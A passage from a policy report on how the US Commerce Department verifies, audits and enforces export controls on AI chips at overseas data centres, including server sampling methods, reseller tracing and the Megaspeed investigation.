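| 2025 | 1,840 | 73 | Not published |

The 2024 total comes from BIS's *Budget Estimates, Fiscal Year 2026*. The figures for China and Hong Kong include the few verifications that BIS approved but never carried out. The total for the two rose from 62 in fiscal 2022 to 238 in fiscal 2023. Fiscal 2023 began days before BIS set its 60-day deadlines for governments that block visits.

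According to the two audits, BIS checks less than 1% of exports. For China and Hong Kong, the share is about seven in every 100,000. BIS objects that most American exports are outside its jurisdiction or, like farm goods, pose little risk. It is right that these shares reveal little about its checks on sensitive technology. The share of high-risk shipments it checks would be much more informative, but BIS has not published it.

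The Office of Inspector General also asked BIS to work out how many high-risk shipments it needs to check. BIS refused, arguing that an arbitrary target would make officers rush. The auditors replied that BIS already sets annual targets for end-use checks. A target based on the number of visits would be a poor guide for AI chips, because a visit to a shop with one controlled instrument counts the same as a visit to a data centre with 36,000 GPUs.

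### What the checks find

BIS has not published the overall share of its checks that had unfavourable results, or the share that concerned AI chips. It has made some checks on AI hardware, including one at Megaspeed in June 2025, but nobody outside the government can tell whether it makes five such checks a year or 200.

The best public figures on outcomes come from the 676 checks related to Russia and Belarus in fiscal 2022 and 2023. Supervisors rated 544 favourable, 38 unfavourable and 94 unverified. Only about 6% found signs of a violation, and in another 14% the officer could not complete the check. BIS combined the two groups when it told the auditors that almost 20% were "non-favorable", which it presented as evidence that the checks work. Unfinished checks can still be useful, since a company that can't be found at its stated address is a bad recipient for controlled goods. These rates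 don't show how much AI hardware has gone missing, because specialists selected shipments that looked risky and were linked to the Russia and Belarus trade, not the AI hardware trade.

BIS could publish such figures every year. The State Department already does so for Blue Lantern, its program of checks on arms exports. Less than a third of the Blue Lantern cases closed in fiscal 2025 were unfavourable, according to *Defense Export Checks Find Compliance Improvements*. A total for AI chips would let Congress judge whether the visits match the size of the trade, without revealing which companies BIS had visited.

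### Counting servers in a data centre

A GPU server has a serial number on its case, and the GPU boards inside have their own. The manufacturer should know which boards it put in which server. Applied to a data centre, BIS's procedure would therefore go roughly like this:

1. Before the visit, BIS gets a list from the manufacturer of the servers it sold for the site and the GPUs in each one.
2. On the day, the officer picks servers from that list at random.
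3. The operator shows the officer where each one is, and the officer reads the number on the case.
4. A technician opens some of the servers so that the officer can check the GPU boards, since someone could have removed the GPUs and left the case.
5. For the rest, the officer uses software to read the GPUs' serial numbers and compares them with the list.

Opening a server is slow and disruptive. The technician has to switch it off, which interrupts a customer's work, and may have to disconnect its liquid cooling. Nvidia's standard management software can list the GPUs in a machine within seconds, but the operator controls the computer that displays the list and could alter the output.

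Nvidia GPUs from the H100 onwards offer stronger evidence, because they can sign a reply with a secret key inside the chip, as in the location checks. The officer still has to make sure the reply comes from the server in the room, because an operator could pass the request over the network to a real GPU in another country. The officer could prevent this by disconnecting the server from the network and plugging a laptop directly into it.

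Prosecutors allege that smugglers have already tried to fool inspectors with false labels. In a March 2026 announcement, *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, the Justice Department alleged that the defendants put serial number stickers on non-working replica servers before a Commerce inspection in Southeast Asia. Some of the same replicas had allegedly been on display when the manufacturer audited the buyer in August 2025. *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026) dates the Commerce inspection to December. The Justice Department did not say in its announcement whether the inspectors were fooled.

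An officer can expose a non-working replica by asking someone to switch it on and run a test calculation. This is easy in a working data centre but harder in a warehouse, where the servers may be boxed and there may be no suitable power supply. Reading the labels on the boxes does not verify that the servers are inside.

### How many servers an officer has to check

An officer does not need to inspect every server to detect a large diversion. If the officer picks servers at random from a large site, the chance of finding at least one gap is:

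chance of finding a gap = 1 − (1 − share missing)^(number checked)

If 2% of the servers are missing, each server the officer picks has a 98% chance of being there. The chance that all 150 are there is 0.98^150, or about 5%, so the officer has about a 95% chance of finding at least one missing server.

| Share of servers missing | Chance that a sample of 150 finds a gap | Sample needed for a 95% chance |
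|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 14% | 2,995 |
| 0.5% | 53% | 598 |
| 1% | 78% | 299 |
| 2% | 95% | 149 |
| 5% | Over 99.9% | 59 |

A sample of 150 servers works about as well at a site with 50,000 servers as at one with 5,000, and slightly better at a small site. If 10 of a site's 500 servers are missing, the chance that the sample includes at least one of them is about 97%.

The 500 racks planned for ByteDance in Malaysia would hold 9,000 removable trays, 18 per rack, with four GPUs in each tray. If 2% of the trays were missing, that would be 720 GPUs, worth about $50 million at the reported price of a rack. An officer who checked 150 trays at random would very probably notice. But if only nine trays were missing, with 36 GPUs worth about $2.5 million, the same sample would reveal a missing tray only 14% of the time. Sampling therefore works well for catching an operator that sends away a large part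 of its hardware, but not for catching an employee who steals a few trays.

### What the calculation assumes

The officer has to choose individual trays at random from across the whole site, even though this means much more walking than checking all 144 trays in eight racks. If the operator had replaced ten whole racks with replicas, a sample of eight racks would have only about a 15% chance of including at least one of them. The sample also has to be drawn from the manufacturer's list, because an operator that had diverted servers could leave them off its own inventory.

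The officer also needs access to the whole site. If the operator can keep 2% of its servers behind a locked door, it can claim that all the missing servers are there. The officer should record any server they can't reach as unverified rather than replace it with one that is easier to see.

The serial numbers must also be authentic. If replicas with copied labels pass as real servers, the officer won't discover that any servers are missing, no matter how large the sample is. It is therefore better to check 150 servers thoroughly than to read 1,000 labels.

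Even when all these assumptions hold, a gap does not prove diversion, because GPUs break and owners send them back for repair or replacement. If 2% of the servers were away for repair, a sample of 150 would turn up three gaps on average at a site that had diverted nothing. The officer therefore has to compare each gap with the manufacturer's repair records before recommending a rating. A sample with no gaps is strong evidence that fewer than about 2% of the servers are missing, but it does not prove that every server is there.

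### What one visit cannot show

A favourable rating describes the site only on the day of the visit. The owner can move the servers the next day, and BIS may not find out until it returns. Repeat visits make this riskier for the owner, especially if they are unpredictable.

Advance notice also gives a dishonest operator time to prepare. The operator would struggle to fake thousands of working GPUs, but it could borrow real ones. An operator with two data centres might show BIS the same servers twice by moving them from one site to the other. Officers can catch this by comparing serial numbers from both visits or by visiting both sites on the same day.

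Advance notice is even more useful for hiding a customer, because an operator can suspend an account for an afternoon without moving any hardware. Even if nobody hides anything, an officer inspecting a rack can't tell who has logged in to it without examining the operator's customer accounts and usage logs.

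## Auditing security controls and remote customers

An officer with a list of serial numbers can check in a day or two whether a data centre still has its GPUs. It takes longer to judge whether an intruder could use them or to find out who is renting them, because most of the evidence is in software, contracts and staff habits.

FedRAMP, the US government's programme for certifying cloud services, has a useful test for any security measure. Its *Rev5 Control Guidance* requires assessors to determine whether the measure is "implemented correctly, operating as intended, and producing the desired outcome". If a data centre requires visitors to have an escort, for example, a copy of the rule proves little. An auditor can check door logs to see whether the guards follow the rule, and try to slip in behind an employee to find out whether it works.

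### What to examine at the site

An auditor needs evidence in at least seven areas, and no one person is likely to have the skills for all of them.

| Area | Documents and interviews | Logs and tests | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical entry | Floor plans, visitor rules, interviews with guards | Door logs compared with camera footage, attempts to get in | Physical security |
| Staff vetting | Personnel files, interviews with contractors | Calls to former employers | Background investigation in the local language |
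| Network separation | Network diagrams | Attempts to reach one customer's servers from another's | Network engineering |
| Administrator accounts | Written approval for each account | Account lists and login records taken straight from the system | Cloud security |
| Model weights | List of storage devices and interfaces | Attempt to copy out a dummy file | AI infrastructure and security |
| Incident reporting | Response plan, past reports | Alerts compared with reports, a staged incident | Incident response |
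| Barred suppliers | Purchase orders, inventory | Inspection of devices and their built-in software | Hardware and procurement |

Break-in tests are probably the best evidence of how well a site prevents physical entry. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) included them in its 2025 guidelines for validated end users by naming a control from NIST 800-53, a catalogue of security measures published by the National Institute of Standards and Technology, another Commerce agency. If the owner has agreed to a test, the auditor can keep the date from the guards, whereas BIS's own inspectors can rarely arrive unannounced.

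Staff vetting is harder for an outsider to check. The guidelines called for extra vetting of anyone who had worked for a company headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country. In Johor, where Chinese companies are large customers, that could cover many experienced technicians. Private investigators can phone former employers but can't check names against government intelligence files. Local privacy or discrimination law may also limit what the operator can ask its staff.

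To test network separation, the auditor opens an ordinary customer account and tries to reach other customers' machines from it. The most important target is the management network, which technicians use to restart servers and reinstall their software. Someone who breaks into it can take over a server without the customer's password.

An administrator already has that power, so the auditor needs a complete list of administrator accounts. The operator's spreadsheet may leave out accounts held by a former employee or a supplier's support desk. The auditor should also check where administrators log in from, because an engineer in Shenzhen can run the servers at a well-guarded site in Malaysia.

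To test how well model weights are protected, the auditor can put a dummy file of the same size on the storage system and try to copy it out. An AI engineer also has to find every interface that can read the weights, since backups and debugging tools are easy to forget. Good storage security helps keep an American company's model from Chinese intruders when the company hosts it abroad, but if ByteDance trains its own model on rented GPUs, the same security mostly protects ByteDance's weights.

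Storage tests also provide little evidence that the know-how behind a model is secure. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026), by the American research institute RAND, lists 44 ways such know-how could leak and notes that a short conversation or a glimpse of a screen can convey some of it.

A site with no reported incidents may be secure, or its staff may have missed intrusions. The auditor can compare the monitoring system's alerts with the staff's incident reports, but staging an incident gives better evidence. For example, the auditor could have someone remove a GPU tray from its rack, then time how long the staff take to notice and start a report.

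The guidelines also required operators to stop depending on equipment that the Federal Communications Commission lists as a security risk, such as Huawei's network gear and Hikvision's cameras, and on advanced chips and networking equipment from companies headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country. Purchase orders are weak evidence of compliance because manufacturers often sell the same camera under several brands. A specialist may have to open the device or read its built-in software, with the landlord's permission if the landlord owns it.

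### Tracing customers and measuring their use

An operator can pass all these tests while renting its GPUs to a prohibited customer. If an auditor only asks for a customer list, a dishonest operator can leave that customer off it.

Starting the audit from the hardware is safer. The auditor takes the inventory of GPUs and asks the operator to account for each one as rented to a named customer, used by the operator, idle or broken. The auditor then checks the answers against invoices, bank receipts and usage logs. To hide a large customer, the operator would have to falsify all of these records consistently. This work requires a forensic accountant and someone who can read cloud logs.

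The November 2026 rule classifies customers by where they or their ultimate parents have their headquarters. The auditor cannot rely on the place of registration, because many Chinese technology companies have a holding company in the Cayman Islands and a headquarters in Beijing or Shenzhen. To find the ultimate parent, the auditor looks up the customer's shareholders in the company register, then the shareholders of any that are companies, and so on up the chain. The parent's published accounts are a useful cross-check, since they normally name its main subsidiaries.

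Some company registers keep shareholders' names private, and a nominee can hold shares on someone else's behalf. The auditor then has to rely on other signs of who controls the company, such as who signs the contracts, where the directors work and whose bank account pays the bills. An investigator who reads Chinese would help greatly.

For the data-centre operators themselves, the 2025 guidelines covered debts to Chinese companies as well as those companies' shareholdings, because a lender can influence a company as much as a shareholder can. Operators listed on an allied country's stock exchange could leave out only investments below 1% or $1 million, whichever was lower. The guidelines also used the tests of foreign influence that the US government applies to contractors with classified information. BIS could ask for the same information about an operator's largest customers, though a customer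 with other suppliers might refuse.

Resellers are legitimate businesses, and many cloud companies depend on them. But an auditor should look more closely when a company with ten employees rents thousands of GPUs, when its contract allows resale, or when its payments closely follow deposits from another company. Under the October 2024 rule, BIS asked data centres applying to be validated end users for a plan describing how much computing each type of use would need. An auditor could compare the plan with actual use and ask about any large difference.

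The auditor then has to add up the TPP of all the GPUs assigned to the customer at the same time. Monthly bills may not show the peak. A bill for 360,000 H100-hours in a 30-day month could mean 500 GPUs running all month (7.9 million TPP) or 1,000 GPUs running for half the month (15.8 million TPP, which is above the rule's threshold of 12 million). The auditor therefore needs the operator's records of when it assigned and reclaimed each GPU.

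### Three sites, two resellers and one Chinese company

Suppose an operator has data centres in Johor, Singapore and the nearby Indonesian island of Batam, and runs them as one system. Its GPUs arrived before November 2026, without licences. A company headquartered in Shenzhen wants to train a language model on them and rents access through two resellers, neither of which has a Chinese parent company.

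| Site | Customer on the contract | GPUs | TPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Johor | Reseller A | 2 GB200 racks (144 GPUs) | 5,760,000 |
| Singapore | Reseller A | 300 H100s | 4,740,000 |
| Batam | Reseller B | 1 GB200 rack (72 GPUs) | 2,880,000 |
| Total | | 516 GPUs | 13,380,000 |

Every site and every reseller is below the threshold, including Reseller A, whose two rentals total 10,500,000 TPP. An operator could check each site and each customer separately and find nothing wrong. To detect the violation, someone must establish that the sites are linked and that both resellers serve the same company.

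| What the auditor has to establish | Records that would show it | Who holds them |
|---|---|---|
| The three sites work as one | Network diagrams, job-scheduling settings, logs of data copied between sites | The operator, with telecoms companies holding the fibre contracts |
| How many GPUs each reseller has | Assignment logs, invoices | The operator |
| Both resellers serve the same user | Network traffic, login keys, copies of the same software | The operator |
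| The user's name | Resale contracts, customer accounts, payments | The resellers and their banks |
| The user's headquarters and ultimate parent | Company registers, group accounts | Public registries and the company itself |
| The work is not an exempt recommender system | Job logs, training code | The Shenzhen company, and partly the operator |

Network traffic is a good place to start. GPUs training one model across three sites have to exchange a lot of data, so the operator's logs would show Reseller A's servers in constant contact with Reseller B's. Unrelated resellers would rarely have a reason for that. The logs record which servers communicated with each other and how much data they sent, so the auditor doesn't need to read the data.

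If the Shenzhen company ran a finished model separately at each site, there might be little traffic between the sites. The auditor would have to find another connection, such as the same login key in both resellers' accounts. If the company was careful enough to use separate keys and staff, the auditor could find the connection only in the resellers' own records.

The operator therefore knows enough to become suspicious but may not know the customer's name. The resellers know the name but aren't bound by licence conditions, and BIS can't easily force a Singapore company to open its files. When the operator next applies for chips, BIS could close this gap by making the new licence conditional on resale contracts that require every reseller to name its customers and to impose the same duty on any reseller it supplies.

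The operator could still argue that the sites are not linked. Three buildings that share only an owner and a billing system probably don't fit Morrison Foerster's description of linked sites, so the same 516 GPUs might not need a remote-access licence.

### Which standard to audit against

| Standard | Main purpose | Who verifies it | Customer ownership |
|---|---|---|---|
| FedRAMP High | Protect sensitive federal data in the cloud | Accredited private assessors and federal agencies | Not covered |
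| BIS guidelines of 2025 | Protect exported chips and advanced model weights | Accredited private assessors and BIS | Partly covered |
| RAND's security levels | Protect model weights against increasingly capable attackers | No official assessor | Not covered |

FedRAMP High is the most developed of the three, with about 400 controls and an established profession of assessors. Spheron, a company that rents out GPUs, says it is becoming "Class D" under the programme's 2026 rules. The consultancy Elevate Consult says the highest class still requires a partner agency in the US government. A Malaysian operator with no federal customers would struggle to find one, but it could hire an accredited assessor to check the same controls, as the 2025 guidelines allowed.

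The more serious problem is that FedRAMP, which exists to protect customers' data from intruders, doesn't check whether a customer should have access to American chips. ByteDance could therefore rent 36,000 GPUs at a site that met every FedRAMP requirement.

In a 2024 report, RAND defined five security levels by the type of attacker each is meant to stop. The researchers identified 38 ways to steal AI model weights and estimated how feasible each was for different types of attacker, according to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by Irregular, the security company whose chief executive co-wrote the report. A Level 1 site can stop amateurs, a Level 3 site can stop criminal syndicates and insiders, and a Level 5 site could plausibly withstand a top-priority operation by one of the world's most capable states.

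Level 5 is the relevant goal if the Chinese government badly wants an American model stored abroad, but it would be a poor standard for passing an audit. Even the best current practice at leading AI companies falls short of it, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*. The design in RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* gives an idea of what Level 5 would require. Engineers could build such a data center with proven technology, but its limited connections, fixed software and restricted physical access would rule out most ordinary cloud business.

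Standards writers have made less progress with shared clouds. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* limits its comparison of existing standards to data centres with one owner and one tenant, because the problem becomes "fractal" under other arrangements. A Malaysian cloud with dozens of tenants is one of those harder cases.

*AI Data Center Security Analysis*, a NIST draft by Guo and Tomlinson (2026), covers shared AI data centres and discusses threats including insiders, attacks between tenants and the interception of traffic between sites that train a model together. But the draft is voluntary for private companies. It also leaves the site perimeter, the building, the supply chain and staff to a related project, as the law firm Wiley explains in *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026).

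The 2025 guidelines are the best starting point for BIS because they combine site security with checks on owners and users. They have probably lapsed with the AI Diffusion Rule, but BIS could copy the useful parts into individual licences. A site that hosts advanced American weights needs the strict rules on storage and staff. For a site that only rents GPUs to local banks, BIS could relax those rules and focus on checking for reselling.

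### Who in government could do the work

There appears to be no public record of a US government security audit of an overseas AI data centre. The visits that have become public, such as the one to Megaspeed, were end-use checks. BIS keeps licence files confidential, so it may have carried out an audit without announcing it. Private auditors assess data centres around the world for commercial certificates such as ISO 27001 and SOC 2, but they do this for the operators and their customers.

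BIS has technical staff, and the director of its division for AI, computers and telecommunications is the contact for technical questions about the November rule. Engineers who assess chips for export licences should be able to calculate TPP and spot an implausible explanation for a large order. Testing a network by breaking into it takes different skills, and BIS would probably have to hire or borrow people for that.

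NIST has more of the relevant security knowledge, since it publishes the catalogue of security controls that FedRAMP is based on. Guo, from its computer security division, and Tomlinson, from its Center for AI Standards and Innovation, wrote its AI data-centre draft. Both groups are part of the Commerce Department, so the Secretary could assign them to help BIS without asking another department. But NIST relies on companies to share problems with it voluntarily, and they might share less if its staff could cause them to lose a licence. It would be better to have NIST write the audit procedure and train the auditors than to send its staff on inspections.

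The Energy Department's national laboratories run some of the world's most powerful supercomputers. The department also reviews cloud services, and its *DOE FedRAMP Amplification Guidance* (2025) bars its offices from buying one until a designated official has reviewed the service's FedRAMP authorisation and approved its use. People who do these reviews could judge an overseas operator's security file from Washington, and laboratory engineers could join the more difficult visits.

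The Defense Department already inspects contractors for foreign influence and weak security, and it is developing rules specifically for AI. Its *AI Cybersecurity Risk Management Tailoring Guide* covers AI systems from purchase to disposal. A law passed in December 2025 also directs the department to write a security framework that covers model weights, according to OSIbeyond's *CMMC Is Getting an AI Upgrade*, a contractor's guide. The department may be less useful abroad, because a host government could accept a Commerce official more easily than a Pentagon team.

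The Departments of Energy and Defense already help decide which data centres become validated end users, so BIS has a channel for asking them for inspectors. But neither department is required to supply any, and both need their security engineers for their own systems.

### The case for and against private auditors

On practical grounds, private firms are the best candidates to conduct these audits. They already employ people who test networks and review access logs, and they can add staff faster than a federal agency. A private auditor also enters at the operator's invitation, which is usually much simpler than arranging a visit by US officials. BIS could therefore require annual audits at sites that its own officers might visit once.

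The main objection is that the operator usually chooses and pays the auditor. After an unfavorable report, the operator could lose its next shipment of GPUs and the auditor could lose a client. FedRAMP has the same conflict, since cloud companies pay for their own assessments, but a federal agency reviews the evidence before trusting the service with its data. A Malaysian operator's audit might get no such review unless BIS had enough technical staff to check the reports.

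Private auditors also lack BIS's subpoena power and access to intelligence, so they may never learn that a customer's director has ties to the Chinese military. Smugglers can try to deceive them with replica servers, as prosecutors allege happened in the Southeast Asian case.

BIS has already written independence rules for one kind of private checker, the laboratories that test H200-class chips bound for China. A laboratory must have no stake in the deal and gain nothing from the export except its testing fee. BIS can revoke a laboratory's qualification at any time and for any reason. Exporters using that laboratory then can't get case-by-case review until they find a qualified replacement, so they have a reason to avoid laboratories with a doubtful reputation.

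These rules would also work well for security auditors, but they let the exporter choose the laboratory. A laboratory that owns no shares in the exporter may still have an incentive to be lenient because it wants to be hired again.

In a 2013 paper, Esther Duflo and three other economists reported an experiment that changed how pollution auditors were assigned and paid in the Indian state of Gujarat. Under the usual system, factories chose and paid their auditors, who often reported emissions just below the legal limit. For a second group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and rechecked some of their work. These auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report that a reading complied with the limit, and the factories they audited reduced their pollution. An auditor chosen and paid by a cloud company faces much the same financial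 pressure, although a customer list is harder to recheck than a smokestack's emissions.

For data centres, BIS could keep a list of approved audit firms, assign one to each site and send its own team to repeat a few audits. Operators would still pay for the audits, which would cost little compared with a large cluster. Collecting the money is difficult because the Export Control Reform Act bars BIS from charging fees for licence applications, so paying auditors from a central fund might require a new law. Without one, BIS could use licence conditions to assign the auditor, set the fee and have the operator pay the firm directly.

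## What happens after a problem is found

If an audit shows that a Malaysian operator has sent GPUs to China, or that one of its resellers is hiding a Chinese customer, BIS can respond with anything from a warning letter to a criminal referral. Measures that cut off future chips can be quick and don't require proof of a past violation. Fines and prison sentences usually take much longer, and the US government struggles to enforce them abroad.

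### The choices open to BIS

| Measure | What BIS needs | Effect on a data centre abroad |
|---|---|---|
| Warning letter | Reason to think that a violation occurred | None directly, but BIS can treat a later violation more harshly |
| Stop-shipment letter | A risk of diversion or of a prohibited use | Suppliers that receive the letter can't ship without a new licence |
| Suspending or revoking a licence | No set standard of proof, and no advance notice | The exporter can't ship the remaining chips |
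| Entity List | Specific facts that suggest a threat to US security or foreign policy | Every supplier needs a licence, which BIS often refuses |
| Temporary denial order | Evidence that a violation is imminent | Nobody may supply or service its US-controlled hardware, usually for up to 180 days at a time |
| Civil penalty | Proof of a violation, or a settlement | A fine, sometimes with a longer denial order or compulsory audits |
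| Referral to the Justice Department | Evidence of a wilful violation | Possible arrests, prison sentences and forfeiture |

A stop-shipment letter is probably the most useful first step for AI chips. BIS can use it to tell a supplier such as Nvidia that it now needs a licence for a particular product, country or customer, without first publishing a rule. In April 2025 the government used this power to halt Nvidia's sales of the H20 to China. But a letter binds only the companies that receive it, so a reseller that BIS doesn't know about can keep shipping.

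A listing on the Entity List applies to every supplier at once. A committee of officials from Commerce, State, Defense, Energy and, where appropriate, Treasury can add a company by majority vote. Getting several departments to agree takes time, and the company learns from the published listing that it is under suspicion.

Neither measure removes GPUs the operator already has. A denial order disrupts their use more, because it also forbids other companies to service the operator's US-controlled hardware. The EAR separately forbid anyone to use, finance, store or service an item they know was exported illegally. An operator that knowingly runs smuggled GPUs therefore keeps breaking the rules, as does a bank that knowingly finances them.

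### How large the penalties can be

The maximum civil fine is about $374,000 per violation or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is higher. David Peters, BIS's head of export enforcement, told Congress in February 2026 that this was too low to deter violators, according to The Free Press Journal's *US Goes All-In On Export Controls, Bigger Fines, Tougher Enforcement* (2026). He compared it with the limit of $1.2 million per violation for military exports.

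His comparison matters more for small electronic parts than for AI servers. For any deal above about $187,000, the maximum fine is twice the deal's value rather than a fixed amount. A single server with eight B200 GPUs costs roughly half a million dollars, so the maximum fine for diverting one is already about $1 million.

Whether fines deter illegal exports depends mostly on the chance of getting caught. A company that makes a 10% profit on an illegal $100 million sale gains $10 million and risks a fine of up to $200 million. If BIS always imposed the maximum, the expected fine would exceed the profit once the chance of a fine passed 5%. For a smuggler making a 50% profit, the chance would have to pass 25%. BIS often settles for less than the maximum, so in practice the chance of a fine would have to be higher than these figures.

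Courts, not BIS, impose criminal penalties, which apply only to wilful violations. The Export Control Reform Act allows up to 20 years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million per violation. Prosecutors can also seek forfeiture of the goods and the proceeds.

### What an operator with no American assets has to fear

BIS can fine a Malaysian company that has no property, customers or bank accounts in the United States. But the company can probably ignore the fine, because courts generally don't collect penalties for foreign governments.

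The operator has more to fear from losing its suppliers. It needs spare parts and software updates for the GPUs it has, and newer GPUs to compete with other clouds. Its banks and foreign customers may also leave once it appears on the Entity List. This threat is serious for a company that plans to stay in business for ten years, but it hardly matters to smugglers who set up a company for a few shipments, since they can close it and register another under a new name.

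Prosecutors can also charge the people involved. Malaysia and Singapore have extradition treaties with the United States, but they generally extradite only for conduct that is also a crime under their own laws. Breaking a US licence condition may not qualify, though fraud or a false customs declaration made to hide the breach often would. Managers who stay in China are mostly safe from extradition, because China has no extradition treaty with the United States.

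### The Megaspeed investigation

Megaspeed, a Singapore company that imported billions of dollars of Nvidia hardware, is the best-documented test of BIS's response. US agencies rarely discuss open investigations, but they discussed this one in November 2026, after press reports about a relationship between Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and Alice Huang, a former chief executive of Megaspeed who is not related to him. Some US officials suspect her of ties to Chinese intelligence. Beijing rejects the allegation that she is a spy, and Reuters could not verify it, according to The Straits Times' *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026).

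The Commerce Department and Justice Department's *Joint Statement from Department of Commerce and Department of Justice on Megaspeed* (2026), dated 16 November, gives the official account. Commerce opened the investigation in 2024, after its own monitoring found signs of possible diversion. In May 2025 its investigators asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. In June Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list. That month BIS agents also conducted an end-use check at the company with Singaporean law enforcement officers, and interviewed Alice Huang. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation.

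US authorities may have asked for records earlier. Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, told lawmakers about a late-2024 request for records related to Megaspeed, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Counsel Details 2024 U.S. Records Request on Megaspeed* (2026). He did not identify the authority that made it.

The case up to June 2025 is fairly good evidence that BIS can do this work. It noticed a suspicious foreign buyer, sought the supplier's records and got a host government to join a visit. But from June 2024 to February 2026, Megaspeed bought at least $4.8 billion of Nvidia-based hardware, according to trade records cited in YAC News' *U.S. officials restricted Nvidia chip-smuggling inquiry after lawyer's call* (2026). Much of it probably arrived while BIS was investigating the company, which it began doing in 2024. Agents may have lacked the evidence to stop the shipments, or may have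 wanted to see where they went.

Nvidia's decision to stop selling to Megaspeed may also have had gaps. The trade records extend eight months past the "no sell" decision, but the total does not show how much Megaspeed bought in those months. EconoTimes notes questions about whether the restriction covered Megaspeed's affiliates.

Outsiders could not have judged any of this at the time. In October 2025, after the New York Times reported on Megaspeed, Senator Cotton's office wrote to Commerce asking it to investigate the company, though Commerce had begun an investigation at least nine months earlier.

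### The allegation that BIS restricted its own agents

The New York Times published a different account of the Justice Department's takeover on 9 November 2026, relying largely on unnamed current and former officials. Slashdot's *Commerce Dept. Chip Inquiry Was Halted After Nvidia Intervention* (2026) reproduces much of the report. Teter had emailed the agents to ask about the case and told them that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, had given Nvidia permission to contact them. Some officials thought Kessler's dealings with Nvidia broke government procedure and could taint the case. People familiar with the matter said the government moved the case to the Justice Department to avoid that risk.

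Stanciuc (2026), in *Commerce halted its Megaspeed probe after Nvidia's lawyer stepped in*, dates the email to August 2025 and adds that the agents declined to meet Nvidia. The agents forwarded the emails to Kessler, who told them to keep handling the case strictly according to the rules. The Justice Department then asked Commerce to pause its work.

A more serious allegation, which YAC News relayed from a report on Yahoo Finance, is that agents were told in 2025 to clear all contact with Nvidia through Kessler. The instruction came weeks after Teter had telephoned Kessler. Investigators were also separately ordered not to name Megaspeed in external communications. Commerce has not said who gave the Nvidia instruction or whether either order affected the case.

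A BIS spokesman said the bureau "conducts all enforcement strictly by the book". A Commerce official said Kessler had not directed the agents to share information with Nvidia. Nvidia said Teter had contacted the department to provide information, understand the rules and help stop illegal shipments. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

As YAC News points out, the order of events does not show that the call led to the instruction, or that the instruction changed any decision. A large company may be given a single point of contact for ordinary reasons. But Kessler was a poor choice. He is a political appointee who oversees chip licensing as well as enforcement, so Nvidia has good reason to talk to him about policy. Nvidia was also the main source of sales records in this case. If agents had to go through Kessler to ask for those records, he could learn what they were looking for and delay their requests,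 even if he never did either.

The joint statement does not mention Teter's call, the email, the pause or the instruction. Its account is compatible with the Times report, because the August email could have led the Justice Department to take over after the June visit. The remaining disagreement is about why the department took over.

### Charges and blacklisting

The first public charges tied to Megaspeed came on 8 December 2026, about 18 months after the visit. Prosecutors added a Chinese executive, Shuwei "Sam" Shao, to a case they had opened in March against Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang and others (Scribner, *DOJ alleges new Megaspeed ties to Nvidia chip smuggling scheme*, 2026). Prosecutors allege that Shao financed servers for Megaspeed, helped coordinate their shipment to China and used companies he controlled to hide who the orders were for. One of those companies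 develops parts for Chinese missile and radar systems, according to *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China* (The Korea Times, 2026).

Shao faces three conspiracy charges that carry a combined maximum of 30 years in prison. Liaw is awaiting trial, and Chang and Shao are fugitives. Megaspeed is not one of the three defendants, and the Justice Department has said it has no evidence that Jensen Huang broke the law.

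Singapore has made less progress. Its police found insufficient evidence that Alice Huang had committed offences over suspected false declarations about server purchases, The Straits Times reported. They warned her for knowingly giving inaccurate information that played down her role at Megaspeed, and Singapore has barred her from returning. It is still investigating the company and six other people. Singapore asked the United States for help in September 2025 but says it received "limited information or assistance", according to Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026).

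Prosecutors have good reason to keep evidence to themselves before a trial. But BIS needs Singapore's consent for its visits, and Singapore may be less helpful next time if it gets little information in return.

BIS could have put Megaspeed on the Entity List without waiting for the criminal case. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent accused Commerce of ignoring reports that Megaspeed was moving Nvidia technology to China, according to The Express Tribune's *US confirms probing Megaspeed over chip exports* (2026). He said on 13 November that "Commerce has the pen" on blacklisting the company, which suggests that Megaspeed was still not on the Entity List 17 months after BIS visited it.

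The case for waiting is reasonable, since an Entity List entry can prompt suspects to destroy evidence and Nvidia had already said it would stop selling. But Nvidia's "no sell" list doesn't bind a server maker or reseller that already has the chips, whereas an Entity List entry would. If prosecutors' requests to wait routinely delay such entries, referring a case to the Justice Department could give a suspected smuggler more time to buy chips.

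### What the smuggling prosecutions cover

In their joint statement, the two departments defend their record by citing six investigations under the Trump administration, in which 17 defendants were charged with smuggling billions of dollars' worth of semiconductors. Shao was indicted three weeks after the statement, so he is presumably the eighteenth.

Much of the value seems to come from the case against Liaw, which Kessler described to Congress as a "multi-billion dollar scheme". The Justice Department's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged with Conspiring* describes a far smaller case, in which prosecutors accuse Stanley Yi Zheng, Matthew Kelly and Tommy Shad English of seeking millions of dollars' worth of chips from a Californian hardware company to ship to China through Thailand.

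Peters also cited indictments and arrests in Texas and Florida. In the Texas case, businessman Alan Hao Hsu and his company had pleaded guilty by December 2025 to smuggling Nvidia GPUs. Many of the other defendants have yet to stand trial, and those abroad may never do so, so the number of people charged is a poor guide to how many will be convicted.

These cases also have strong links to the United States. Manufacturers assembled the servers in Liaw's case in the United States, according to the Justice Department, and Zheng and his co-defendants allegedly tried to buy from an American supplier. Prosecutors therefore had American witnesses, company records and often an export filing. They would have much less evidence if a Taiwanese manufacturer shipped servers to Malaysia and a local company sent them on to China. The cases against the 17 defendants show that the government can prosecute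 smugglers who buy in the United States, but those smugglers account for only part of the trade.

### Do the record fines involve AI chips?

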